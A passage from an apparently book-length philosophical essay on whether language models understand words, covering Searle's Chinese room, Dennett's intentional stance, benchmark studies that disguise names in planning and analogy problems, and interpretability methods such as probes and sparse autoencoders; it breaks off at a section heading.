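*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the specialists in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Ellie Pavlick (2023) suggests studying the models' internal representations instead of relying on thought experiments. For the word "atom", that would mean finding an internal state that tracks atoms and working out what would count as that state misrepresenting them.

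## Whether a program's symbols can mean anything to the program itself

Even if a researcher found that a state inside a machine tracked atoms and could misrepresent them, John Searle would still deny that running a program was enough for the machine to understand the word "atom". His objection applies to any program, so it doesn't depend on what BACON or the Structure-Mapping Engine leaves out.

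### Restaurant stories in a locked room

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some AI researchers were claiming by the late 1970s that computers already understood some ordinary language. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) took his example from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which wrote programs that answered questions about stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program he used as the Script Applier Mechanism of 1977.

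In one of Searle's sample stories, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people will say he didn't eat it, although this isn't stated. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a *script*, a description of what usually happens in restaurants.

Searle argued against strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it. He was careful not to attribute this claim to Schank. He had no objection to weak AI, his term for using such programs to test theories of the mind.

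To test it, Searle imagines doing the computer's job by hand. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English for matching characters by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and call the characters he sends back answers. Eventually his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's and as good as his answers to questions about English stories, but he understands only the English. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the setting tendentious because it treats a language with over a billion speakers as unintelligible. Any other writing system Searle can't read would work equally well.

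We can apply the renaming test to Searle in the Chinese room. If someone replaces each Chinese character with a new squiggle, both on the cards and in the rules, he carries on as before. If someone replaces "hamburger" with "G17" in the English story, he has to guess what the man ordered. The difference suggests, as Searle argues, that he uses the meaning of the English word but only the shapes of the Chinese characters. It doesn't prove this, because the first replacement covers everything he uses to answer in Chinese, while the second leaves out his memory, where he keeps what he knows about hamburgers.

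### Why more data would not help

The argument has three premises:

- Programs are formal. They consist of operations on symbols that the machine identifies by shape alone.
- Minds have contents. The belief that it is raining is the belief it is because of what it is about, and people can express it in sentences that have no shapes in common.
- Form is not sufficient for content.

It follows that running a program is never sufficient for having a mind. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the room is supposed to make convincing, because the man in it works with the form of the symbols without understanding what any of them mean.

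Newman's and Putnam's reinterpretation arguments also suggest that relations among symbols don't determine what the symbols are about. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that an ambiguity prevents language models from connecting words to definite concepts, and concludes that they don't understand their own dialogues. Searle thinks a program's symbols have no meaning at all, except to the people who write and use the program, which is a stronger claim than that the symbols are ambiguous.

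Suppose programmers gave the Structure-Mapping Engine a million statements about atoms and rules for reasoning with them. As Searle puts it, "All the computer has is more symbols." In the room, this would mean more cards and a longer rulebook. The man could now match the squiggle for "atom" with the squiggles for "charge" and "molecule", but he wouldn't understand those squiggles either. Adding a note to explain what "atom" stands for wouldn't help, because the note would be in Chinese too.

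### The systems reply

Critics at Berkeley replied that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters. They held that the whole system understands the story, even though the man doesn't. Similarly, no single neuron in a Chinese reader's brain understands Chinese.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that nothing in him would.

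This step assumes that a person understands whatever any part of him understands. Searle's opponents can reject that assumption and say that the man now contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese, which share very little information. Searle replies that the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". His opponents deny that the Chinese system knows only this, so he needs a further argument for it.

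Searle makes a stronger argument when he asks his opponents why anyone should believe in a second system that understands. They can't just cite its good answers, because the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding. He adds that at some level of description his stomach also processes information and runs programs, yet nobody thinks it understands anything. His opponents therefore need a standard for understanding that includes the Chinese system and excludes the stomach.

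### The robot reply

Critics at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle replies that adding these causal relations with the outside world already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese characters he receives come from the camera and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. A microscope that could detect single atoms would likewise only give him more symbols he doesn't understand.

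On the causal theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan, whoever handles a symbol does not have to know how it is connected to the world. A child can think about horses without knowing how light from a horse affects her eyes, and her neurons know nothing about it. If these theories are right, the robot's symbols could be about hamburgers even if the man inside never learned that they were. Simon and Eisenstadt's reply, that programs can associate words with what their sensors detect, relies on the same kind of connection.

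Someone who holds such a theory can still accept Searle's official conclusion, because the same program without the camera would lack the connection. The argument is therefore much stronger against programs alone than against robots that run them.

### Simulated rain and simulated sums

Searle thinks a machine could understand. Brains are machines in his view, and they produce intentionality through their physical and chemical structure. Martians made of different stuff might have it too. But he argues that a program simulating every neuron of a Chinese speaker would not be enough for understanding. He compares the simulation to a man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, he says, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't drench anyone.

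Simulated rain doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated pocket calculator gives real sums. If understanding is more like addition than rain, a good enough simulation of it is real understanding. Searle assumes it is like rain, so that a simulation leaves out what matters. But he doesn't specify which property of neurons produces intentionality, so nobody can check whether a computer chip has it.

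### A coin detector in Panama

Searle's argument relies on a contrast between his own words, which have original intentionality, and the computer's symbols, whose intentionality is derived from people. Daniel Dennett rejects this contrast. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes an American drinks machine, which he calls a "two-bitser", with a device that detects quarters. When somebody inserts a quarter, the device enters a state he calls Q. It sometimes also enters Q when somebody inserts a worthless metal disc, and we call that a mistake.

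American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so standard machines can't tell the two apart. In the United States, the machine makes a mistake if it accepts a quarter-balboa. If a drinks company in Panama then picks the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, accepting a US quarter becomes the mistake. State Q now means something different, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

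Searle could agree with all of this, because what the machine's state means depends only on how its owners use it. Dennett differs in claiming that people are like the machine. He asks us to imagine someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect his capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and over four centuries it makes plans that its designer never foresaw. Anyone who says artefacts have only derived intentionality must say the same of this robot. But in Richard Dawkins's account, natural selection built us as survival machines for our genes, so Dennett concludes that our intentionality is as derived as the robot's.

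It doesn't quite follow that our thoughts have derived intentionality. Derived intentionality depends on an interpreter, and Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. If natural selection gave our thoughts their content, it did so without interpreting them, so their intentionality is original in the sense used here.

Dennett's argument is stronger against a further assumption, that there is always an exact fact about what a thought means. If two interpretations fit a creature's history and behaviour equally well, he thinks nothing else could make one of them correct. Searle takes it as obvious that he knows what his English words mean. Dennett thinks people have no special authority about this, because the meaning of the two-bitser's state could change without any internal change, and so, in principle, could the meaning of our own states.

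### Beliefs as a way of predicting

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, proposes a standard for whether a system has beliefs, and the standard doesn't mention original intentionality. We can adopt what he calls the *intentional stance* towards anything by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. If these predictions are reliable for a wide range of the system's behaviour, then on his view it has beliefs, and there is nothing more to having them.

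In one of his examples, a woman answers the telephone and tells her husband to pick up some wine, since he is bringing his boss home to dinner. A listener can predict that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. Making the same prediction from physics alone would require calculating the movements of an enormous number of particles.

The standard is less generous than it first seems. Dennett excludes a lectern, even though it behaves just as it should if it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We already knew that it would stay put, and the supposed beliefs don't help us predict anything else. Searle's stomach fails for the same reason, since nobody predicts digestion better by attributing beliefs about hamburgers to the stomach.

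A thermostat is a marginal case of belief. We could say it believes that the room is too cold, but it has no concept of heat, and the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett therefore replaces the words with letters, much as the renaming test does, so that the thermostat believes only that the A is too F. He then imagines giving it the ability to recognise shivering people, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything but heating, and so harder to interpret F as anything but cold. Other interpretations always remain possible in principle, but eventually none is practical.

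### Does the engine have the concept of an atom?

Dennett doesn't discuss the Structure-Mapping Engine in these works, but his standard is easy to apply to it. We would credit the program with the concept of an atom and use this to predict what it will do. The program can't take questions in English, so someone would have to rewrite them as descriptions.

| Question | Expected from someone with the concept | What the engine does |
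|---|---|---|
| Which part of the atom corresponds to the sun? | The nucleus | Pairs the nucleus with the sun |
| Is the analogy just as close if the atom's description uses PULLS for ATTRACTS? | Yes | No longer pairs the two attractions |
| Does gravity cause the nucleus to attract the electron? | Hardly, because the electrical force is vastly stronger | Seems to infer that it does |
| Which is larger, the atom or its nucleus? | The atom | Has no information about size |
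| What happens to the atom's charge if it loses an electron? | It becomes more positive | Has no rule for removing anything |

The prediction succeeds only for the pairing that the researchers built the example to show. We could have predicted that pairing, and the failures too, from the program's matching rules. Attributing the concept to the program is therefore nearly as pointless as attributing beliefs to the lectern. At most, we might credit the engine with something like the thermostat's beliefs, such as the belief that k1 is related to k2 as k3 is to k4.

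If a program did better on such questions, there would be more reason to say it has the concept. PHINEAS would do slightly better on questions about liquids, and a current language model would usually answer all five of these correctly, even if they were reworded in many ways. By Dennett's standard, how far we should credit such a model with the concept depends on how well that attribution holds up across other questions and tasks.

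Searle would say that none of the three programs understands anything. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he says a computer's understanding "is zero", not partial like his understanding of German.

### What would change either verdict

Searle admits that if a robot behaved just like us, we would rightly suppose that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that it was following a formal program, we would stop supposing so. Dennett doesn't think that learning how a system works is a reason to stop attributing beliefs to it. He imagines Martians so good at physics that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he telephones an order for shares. They would still miss a real pattern in what people do if they didn't see that he could have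 placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market.

Dennett seems to be right that having a mechanism can't disqualify a system from understanding, because brains have mechanisms too. Searle would say that this mechanism is special, because a man can carry it out without understanding anything. But that disqualifies the robot only if the man's lack of understanding means the whole system lacks it too, which is the point at issue in the systems reply.

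The two positions also differ on whether a system's errors are evidence about its understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, Bishop (2021) argues that computation can't understand anything and that this explains AI systems' errors. Searle's argument doesn't support this explanation, because the man in the room makes no errors. If a system can give perfect answers without understanding, bad answers must have some other cause, and improvements in the answers don't count against Searle either. By Dennett's standard, persistent errors would be evidence against understanding, and their disappearance would be evidence for it.

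### Understanding and consciousness

Searle asks what it would be like for him to do what the program does, so his evidence comes from the man's conscious experience. He later made the link to consciousness explicit, arguing in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that a state can have intentionality only if it could, at least in principle, become conscious. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) also interprets the original argument as being about consciousness, and describes its target as the "internal, subjective aspect of cognition".

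Many others define understanding without mentioning experience. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer define it as causal knowledge about concepts and how they are related. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, a preprint that cites work from 2026, divides understanding into three parts that a system might have separately: capturing the structure of the world, having access to its own internal states, and having subjective experience.

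Searle's Chinese room gives us a reason to separate understanding from consciousness. The man in the room is conscious, so a lack of consciousness can't be why he doesn't understand Chinese. He also lacks some ordinary abilities of a Chinese speaker. If somebody passes him a card that says in Chinese that the building is on fire, he will send out a suitable reply and stay in his chair. The lack of these abilities may be enough to explain why we say he doesn't understand. Searle could answer that a robot would run from the fire and still not understand, but many people find this much less obvious.

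### The room and today's neural networks

Kim argues that the room is persuasive because it depicts the AI of 1980, which had fixed rules and separate symbols. Nothing in the room's rulebook makes "mountain" more like "river" than like any other word. A large language model is a trained network rather than a hand-written rulebook. It represents words as long lists of numbers, and related words tend to have similar lists. Trained networks can also find methods that nobody gave them. One of Kim's examples is a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, using a technique from wave mathematics that was in neither its design nor its training data. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* similarly grants that Searle was arguably right about the programs of his day, but denies that language models have only syntax.

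Kim argues that we can't carry over an intuition about the rulebook to systems that work so differently, but doesn't claim to refute Searle or to show that these models understand. Searle let the man have any formal program, so his premises also cover learned programs. But if the room was our main reason for accepting that form is never sufficient for content, having to imagine a different kind of program could weaken that reason.

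*The Flashcard Sorter* (Brinz, 2025) offers an updated thought experiment. You volunteer for a study in which you sort cards with unfamiliar pictograms into boxes, following a book labelled MODEL. Each day you compare your result with a box you had set aside, and use a second book, TRAINING, to revise the rules in the first. Later, you revise the rules based on a single extra card that arrives each morning. After some months, the police arrest you for explaining how to build bombs. The pictograms were numbers, each box of about 12,000 cards represented a word, and the extra cards were grades from people who had judged your answers. Some of the boxes you trained on represented pictures of bombs.

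In the story, you don't know what the symbols mean, even though you have learned rules, similar boxes for similar words, and data from images, which critics say Searle's room lacks. Brinz claims that if Searle's argument works against the older programs, it also works against language models, but doesn't claim that the argument is sound.

Brinz seems to be right about this, and the story counts against Kim's diagnosis, since the sorter's ignorance is as obvious as that of the man in the room. But the person's ignorance would be obvious with any program, however good, because the story always gives him a job he can do without knowing what it is for. We therefore can't judge the program by his ignorance.

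The story also makes it easy to overlook the rest of the system. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers and performs roughly one multiplication with each of them to produce a word or part of a word. At one multiplication per second, the sorter would take about 5,500 years to produce the same output. This slowness doesn't prove that the system understands, but someone who pictures the sorter spending a few months with some boxes of cards leaves out nearly all of the system that the systems reply is about.

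## What happens when the words given to language models are changed

BACON and the Structure-Mapping Engine work the same way when terms are renamed in both their data and their rules. Researchers who test a language model usually rename terms only in the data. They can replace "attracts" with G17 in a question, but they don't change the billions of adjustable numbers that store what the model has learned about "attracts".

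A complete renaming would probably make little difference to a language model either. If G17 had replaced "attracts" throughout the training text, the model would have learned nearly everything about G17 that it learned about "attracts". Changing the word only in the question is more like changing ATTRACTS to PULLS in one of the engine's two descriptions.

The replacement also matters. A meaningless string such as G17 removes any help the original word gave. A misleading word, such as "repels" for an attraction, also suggests something false.

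### Planning problems in disguise

A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions, each with conditions and effects. The solver must find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) points out that with common-sense tasks it is hard to tell whether a language model is planning or retrieving what it knows about the world. Disguising the names in a problem is one way to find out. Drew McDermott, who coined "wishful mnemonics", introduced such disguises to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs didn't depend on the subject of a problem.

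Most of the tests use Blocksworld, in which a hand stacks blocks on a table. In the disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, "pickup" becomes "attack", "ontable" becomes "planet" and "handempty" becomes "harmony". The rule that the hand must be empty before it picks up a block from the table becomes a rule that there must be harmony before anyone attacks a planet. The question still includes every rule, and conventional planning programs solve both versions equally well.

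Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tried this on GPT-4 with 600 problems of three to five blocks. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, repeated it with o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. The prompts for both models contained no worked examples.

| Problems solved, out of 600 | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
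|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| o1-preview (2024) | 587 | 317 | 224 |

In 2023 the researchers concluded that the models' successes probably came from matching patterns rather than from reasoning. This fits GPT-4's scores but poorly describes o1-preview, which solved more than half of the problems about attacking planets. o1-preview's scores on the two disguised versions are not quite comparable, because the researchers wrote the random-string problems in a formal notation instead of English sentences.

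The researchers also gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld problem each, and 39 found a valid plan. Nobody in the study tried the disguised version, so the results don't show how much the names help people.

#### Harder problems and newer models

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems, and later added models from 2026. It used 45 newly generated problems in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects. Each model had one attempt per problem, and a separate program checked the plans.

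| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

In this table, the models that solve more problems also lose a smaller share of them when random strings replace the names. GPT-4.1, an older model, solved 20 problems with ordinary names and none with random strings.

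Gemini 3.1 Pro may have used what it had learned about some of the domains under their usual names. Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning it wrote before answering and found that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. But it never recognised the other four, and its score fell by just as much in the domains it recognised as in those it didn't. By their figures, with the random strings it solved 97 problems instead of 104 in the recognised domains and 134 instead of 141 in the others.

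Disguising the words also made the model write much more reasoning, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words). The model may therefore have run out of room before finishing some of the missing plans.

#### Which replacement does more harm

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the action and predicate names with meaningless tokens. The model solved 27, 25, 19, 15 and 16 problems respectively. With only 40 problems, the small differences between neighbouring scores mean little, and even the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last scores overlap slightly. The overall decline is still hard to dismiss, since each renamed problem has exactly the same solutions as the original.

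Misleading words can harm a language model's planning much more than irrelevant ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, compared random English words with names chosen by a second language model, which they had trained to make plans fail. One task was to pick up a key and unlock a door in a small grid. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 83 per cent of cases with the original names, 73 per cent with random words and 14 per cent with the deceptive names. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 93, 57 and 16 per cent. The results with deceptive names are close to a worst case, and an ordinary user's odd choice of names would rarely lower success rates so much.

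However, misleading words are not always harder than meaningless strings. o1-preview did better with the misleading words in 2024, though the change of notation may explain that. By contrast, *EvoPlan* (2026), which describes a robot planning system built around a language model, reports that the misleading words were the hardest version for Qwen3-32B and lengthened its reasoning.

### Analogies in a reordered alphabet

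In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including letter puzzles like the ones Copycat solves. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) asked whether this ability depended on the familiar alphabet.

One of Lewis and Mitchell's alphabets is the usual one with b and u swapped, so it begins a, u, c, d, and has b after t. The question includes the whole alphabet. If aucd becomes auce, then qrst should become qrsb, because the last letter changes to the next one in the list. The swap is a consistent renaming, but it is misleading because a reader used to the ordinary alphabet expects u after t. In other puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell replaced the letters with symbols such as punctuation marks, in a stated order.

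The study tested 263 people, with 14 puzzles each, and three models that were already old by 2026. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 per cent right, GPT-3 49 per cent, GPT-4 45 per cent and GPT-3.5 35 per cent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did much worse with the altered ones, and worst with symbols.

The changes also affected people on harder puzzles. When a puzzle had one further complication, such as reversed order, people averaged only 36 per cent across all the alphabets, and their accuracy dropped substantially with symbols.

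#### Analogy or counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to an earlier version of these results and to similar ones by Damian Hodel and Jevin West. They argued that a reordered alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models of the time were known to count badly.

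To separate the two abilities, they let GPT-4 write and run short programs. It used these to look up the positions of letters, but worked out the rule itself. Its accuracy was then about the same as that of 196 people, but clearly worse without the programs.

The experiment makes their explanation plausible, but it changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. GPT-4 without programs was instructed to give only the answer. The version with programs had no such instruction and usually reasoned step by step, which could have improved its results even without the programs. That version was also tested on only 120 puzzles, too few to rule out a modest difference from people.

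One check in Lewis and Mitchell's later paper bears on the counting explanation. They asked each model which letter came immediately before or after another in the altered alphabet, and the models were usually right. But a puzzle may require several such steps, and a model that occasionally slips will make more mistakes in a longer task. Lewis and Mitchell did not test step-by-step prompts or models trained to reason, which they left for later work. Their results are good evidence about quick answers from the models of 2024, but not about what language models can do in general.

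They also found that renaming did almost no harm in digit matrices, where the solver fills in the missing entry of a three-by-three grid. Replacing the digits with symbols lowered GPT-4's score from 81 to 79 per cent and people's from 72 to 70 per cent. The researchers had left out the puzzles that depend on numerical order, so the solver only had to notice which entries were the same, as the Structure-Mapping Engine does with predicates. But when they moved the gap from its usual place in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's score fell to 48 per cent, while people scored 77. A model's performance can therefore depend on a problem's familiar layout even when changing the names hardly affects it.

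### Equations that the model may already know

Unlike BACON, a language model given the headings "distance from the sun" and "orbital period" may not need the numbers to produce Kepler's law, because the law was almost certainly in its training text.

Language models may have memorized a popular set of 120 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. *LLM-SR* (2024) compares these equations with newly designed problems by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text more accurately. Given the scientific context, Mixtral had much lower perplexity on the Feynman equations than on the new ones. The paper's equation-discovery program, which used GPT-3.5, often fitted a Feynman equation on its first attempt. Both results suggest recitation, although simple equations would also be easier to predict and fit.

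*LLM-SRBench* (2025) makes recitation harder with 239 problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Some take a known law and solve it for a different variable. For example, a textbook may give a planet's period as P = 2π√(D³/GM), where D is the planet's distance from the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. Solving for the mass gives M = 4π²D³/(GP²), a less familiar form of the same law. Another 128 problems combine known scientific terms with plausible invented ones, so no textbook contains the whole equation.

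These changes disguise the equation but not the variables. According to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), each problem still comes with a short text describing the variables and the target quantity. A model given the phrase "mass of the sun" can recall Kepler's law and do the algebra. *A-SR* (2026), which tests a newer discovery system on the same problems, acknowledges that memorisation is still a risk, because a rearranged equation may be recognisable and the descriptions provide useful hints. A high score on LLM-SRBench is therefore better evidence of discovery than a high score on Feynman's equations, but it doesn't show how a model would score if the variables were called x and y.

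Renaming the columns might not be enough either. The real distances and periods of the planets are well known, and a model could recognise them under any heading, much as Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Sokoban. Keeping the headings and changing the law would be more revealing. Suppose the table lists three planets at distances 1, 4 and 9 with periods 1, 16 and 81. BACON's rules would form D/P and then D²/P, which is 1 in every row. A model that instead reported Kepler's D³/P² as the constant would be reciting, because D³/P² varies in this table, from 1 to 0.25 to 0.11.

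### Why a score falls

If a model solves fewer problems after a renaming, it may have been relying on remembered examples that it no longer recognises. It may have been using real knowledge, such as the fact that a hand holds whatever it has just picked up. Or it may handle odd strings badly, for instance by copying them wrongly. More than one of these explanations may be true, and we can't tell which from the lower score alone.

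Memory is easiest to detect when the remembered answer is wrong. In a test reported in *When Names Disappear* (2025), researchers asked models to predict the output of programs whose correct output had changed. The models, especially GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, sometimes gave the old output. After the researchers disguised the names in the code, this happened far less, often not at all. The familiar names had apparently helped the models retrieve a stored answer. New problems, like those of Corrêa and colleagues, also rule out memory of particular answers, but a model may still remember a general method. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used a well-known strategy of putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks.

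To test whether a model was using knowledge that the words supplied, researchers can change the words and provide that knowledge in another way. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a key that translated the disguised names in Mystery Blocksworld problems into the ordinary ones, but it still solved only 10 per cent of the problems. This suggests that it couldn't apply the key and plan at the same time.

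Obadinma and Zhu first asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess what each deceptive name stood for, then gave it the problem again with its guesses as the names. It guessed most of the meanings correctly and then planned well, even in cases where it had failed before. So it could work out what the disguised actions did, but often failed to use this when planning with the deceptive names. Part of the improvement may have come from the extra time the second attempt gave the model.

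Strange strings can't be the whole reason that renaming hurts performance, though they may be part of it for weaker models. When Obadinma and Zhu used random English words as the new names in Blocksworld problems, DeepSeek-R1's success still fell from 89 to 56 per cent. The symbols in the digit matrices are odder than any English word, yet they did almost no harm. Debnath and colleagues attribute Qwen's decline entirely to the loss of meaningful names, but they also report that more of its plans contained malformed actions, and some of those could be copying mistakes.

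A model whose score falls may still understand the ordinary words. Most people would also plan more slowly if stacking blocks were described as attacking planets, and we wouldn't conclude that they don't know what a block is. The fall may even be evidence of understanding. Hofstadter complained that the analogy programs made no use of what "water" means. If GPT-5 solves more problems when an action is called "drive" than when it has a random name, the word helps it, whether through knowledge of driving or only through memory of similar sentences.

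### What a steady score shows

A model that does equally well when a problem's words are replaced with random strings has shown that it can work with the problem's structure. GPT-4 had not achieved this in 2023. But the planner Scorpion Maidu does it perfectly, and nobody thinks it knows what a truck is.

The disguised problem also contains nothing to which such knowledge could apply. When random strings replace "truck", "drive" and "Paris", the remaining rules fit counters on a board as well as they fit trucks on roads. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 disguised transport problems, four more than with the ordinary names. In those 34 cases it found a plan that works for anything that obeys the rules, and it would have succeeded even if "truck" had meant nothing to it.

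## Labels that researchers attach to the states of trained networks

Disguised planning problems can't show whether the word "truck" means anything to a language model, but researchers can look inside the model for something that corresponds to trucks. People typed the label ATTRACTS into the Structure-Mapping Engine's data, but no one chose any of the billions of numbers in a trained network to stand for trucks or atoms. Researchers find a pattern in the network's activity and then name it.

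The label that researchers give to a state of a trained network exists only in their notes, so changing "atom" to "G17" there has no effect on the network. To test the label, they have to change the network's activity.

### How researchers find a pattern and name it

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer it computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for each word.

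Researchers can search these lists by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations. To test for information about atoms, they would label a few thousand passages as about atoms or not, record the model's activations for each passage, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activations carry information about whether a passage is about atoms. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this method with theories such as Dretske's, which explain representation in terms of information.

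A probe can find only what somebody has decided to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't have this restriction. It is a second network that splits the activations into many separate features. It calculates a strength f for each feature and tries to rebuild the original activations h from them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed list of numbers for one feature. Training makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals while keeping most of the strengths at zero. The autoencoder might split 4,000 activations into 60,000 features, with fewer than a hundred active at each word.

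These features have numbers instead of names. To label one, someone reads the passages in which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. There are usually too many features for people to do this, so another language model often writes the labels. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons (single units) of GPT-2, an older model. GPT-4 read text marked with a neuron's activity and wrote a short explanation, which served as the label. It then used the label to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers scored the label by how well the prediction matched the actual activity.

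### Scoring the label "atom"

Here is an invented example. A feature's 20 strongest responses all come from physics passages, so the labelling model calls it "atom". People then check 10,000 passages, of which 200 are about atoms:

| | About atoms | Not about atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 150 | 100 |
| Feature inactive | 50 | 9,700 |

The feature is active in 250 passages, and 100 of these (40 per cent) aren't about atoms. It also misses 50 of the 200 passages that are about atoms (25 per cent). The label could still be reported as 98.5 per cent accurate, because it agrees with the feature in 9,850 of the 10,000 passages, but a feature that was never active would score 98 per cent.

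The errors are more useful than the score. Suppose that 85 of the 100 false alarms mention atomic clocks, atomic bombs or phrases such as "an atom of truth", and that all 150 correct detections contain the word "atom" or "atomic". Most of the missed passages discuss nuclei and electrons without using either word. The label "contains the word 'atom' or 'atomic'" would then fit 235 of the 250 active passages. If only five inactive passages contain either word, the new label is much better than the old one. In that case, the researchers have found a detector for a few strings of letters, although the first label suggested that it detected a concept.

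### Harding's three conditions

A feature could match passages about atoms perfectly and still play no part in what the model does. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
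- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She draws these conditions from existing philosophical work and treats them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. Her main contribution is a proposed experiment for each one.

To show that a network's state carries information about a label, a probe must predict the label correctly on text outside the probe's training set. This is the easiest condition to meet, and a powerful probe can succeed largely because of what it learned in its own training. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that probes could learn to predict labels randomly assigned to words. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) warns that the pitfalls of probing can lead to premature or incorrect claims.

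To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers remove that information, disturb everything else as little as possible, and see whether the output gets worse in the way they expected. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If they remove the information about whether the subject is singular and the model then produces each word half the time, it was using that information. If it instead produces "was" 99 per cent of the time, they have probably disturbed something else.

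The test for misrepresentation starts from a mistake the model makes. Suppose BERT, a language model from 2018, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and one possible explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers can change BERT's activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, this supports the explanation. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state wrong in general, but in this test the task determines what counts as wrong.

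It is hard to change only one property in these experiments, because the same activations carry information about many. Harding suggests using other probes to check that the other properties have hardly changed, but nobody can train a probe for every property.

Some researchers don't think the third condition is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own, so a test for representation needn't include misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the condition redundant for its own purposes. Still, if correcting a state improves the output, that is good evidence for the state's label, because a researcher relying on a wrong label would usually make the wrong correction.

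A feature that passed all three tests for "this passage is about atoms" would represent a fact about the passage, but it might not also represent atoms. Harding deliberately leaves the grounding problem aside, and her examples are mostly grammatical properties, which a feature can represent correctly or incorrectly based on the text alone.

### Plausible labels that failed

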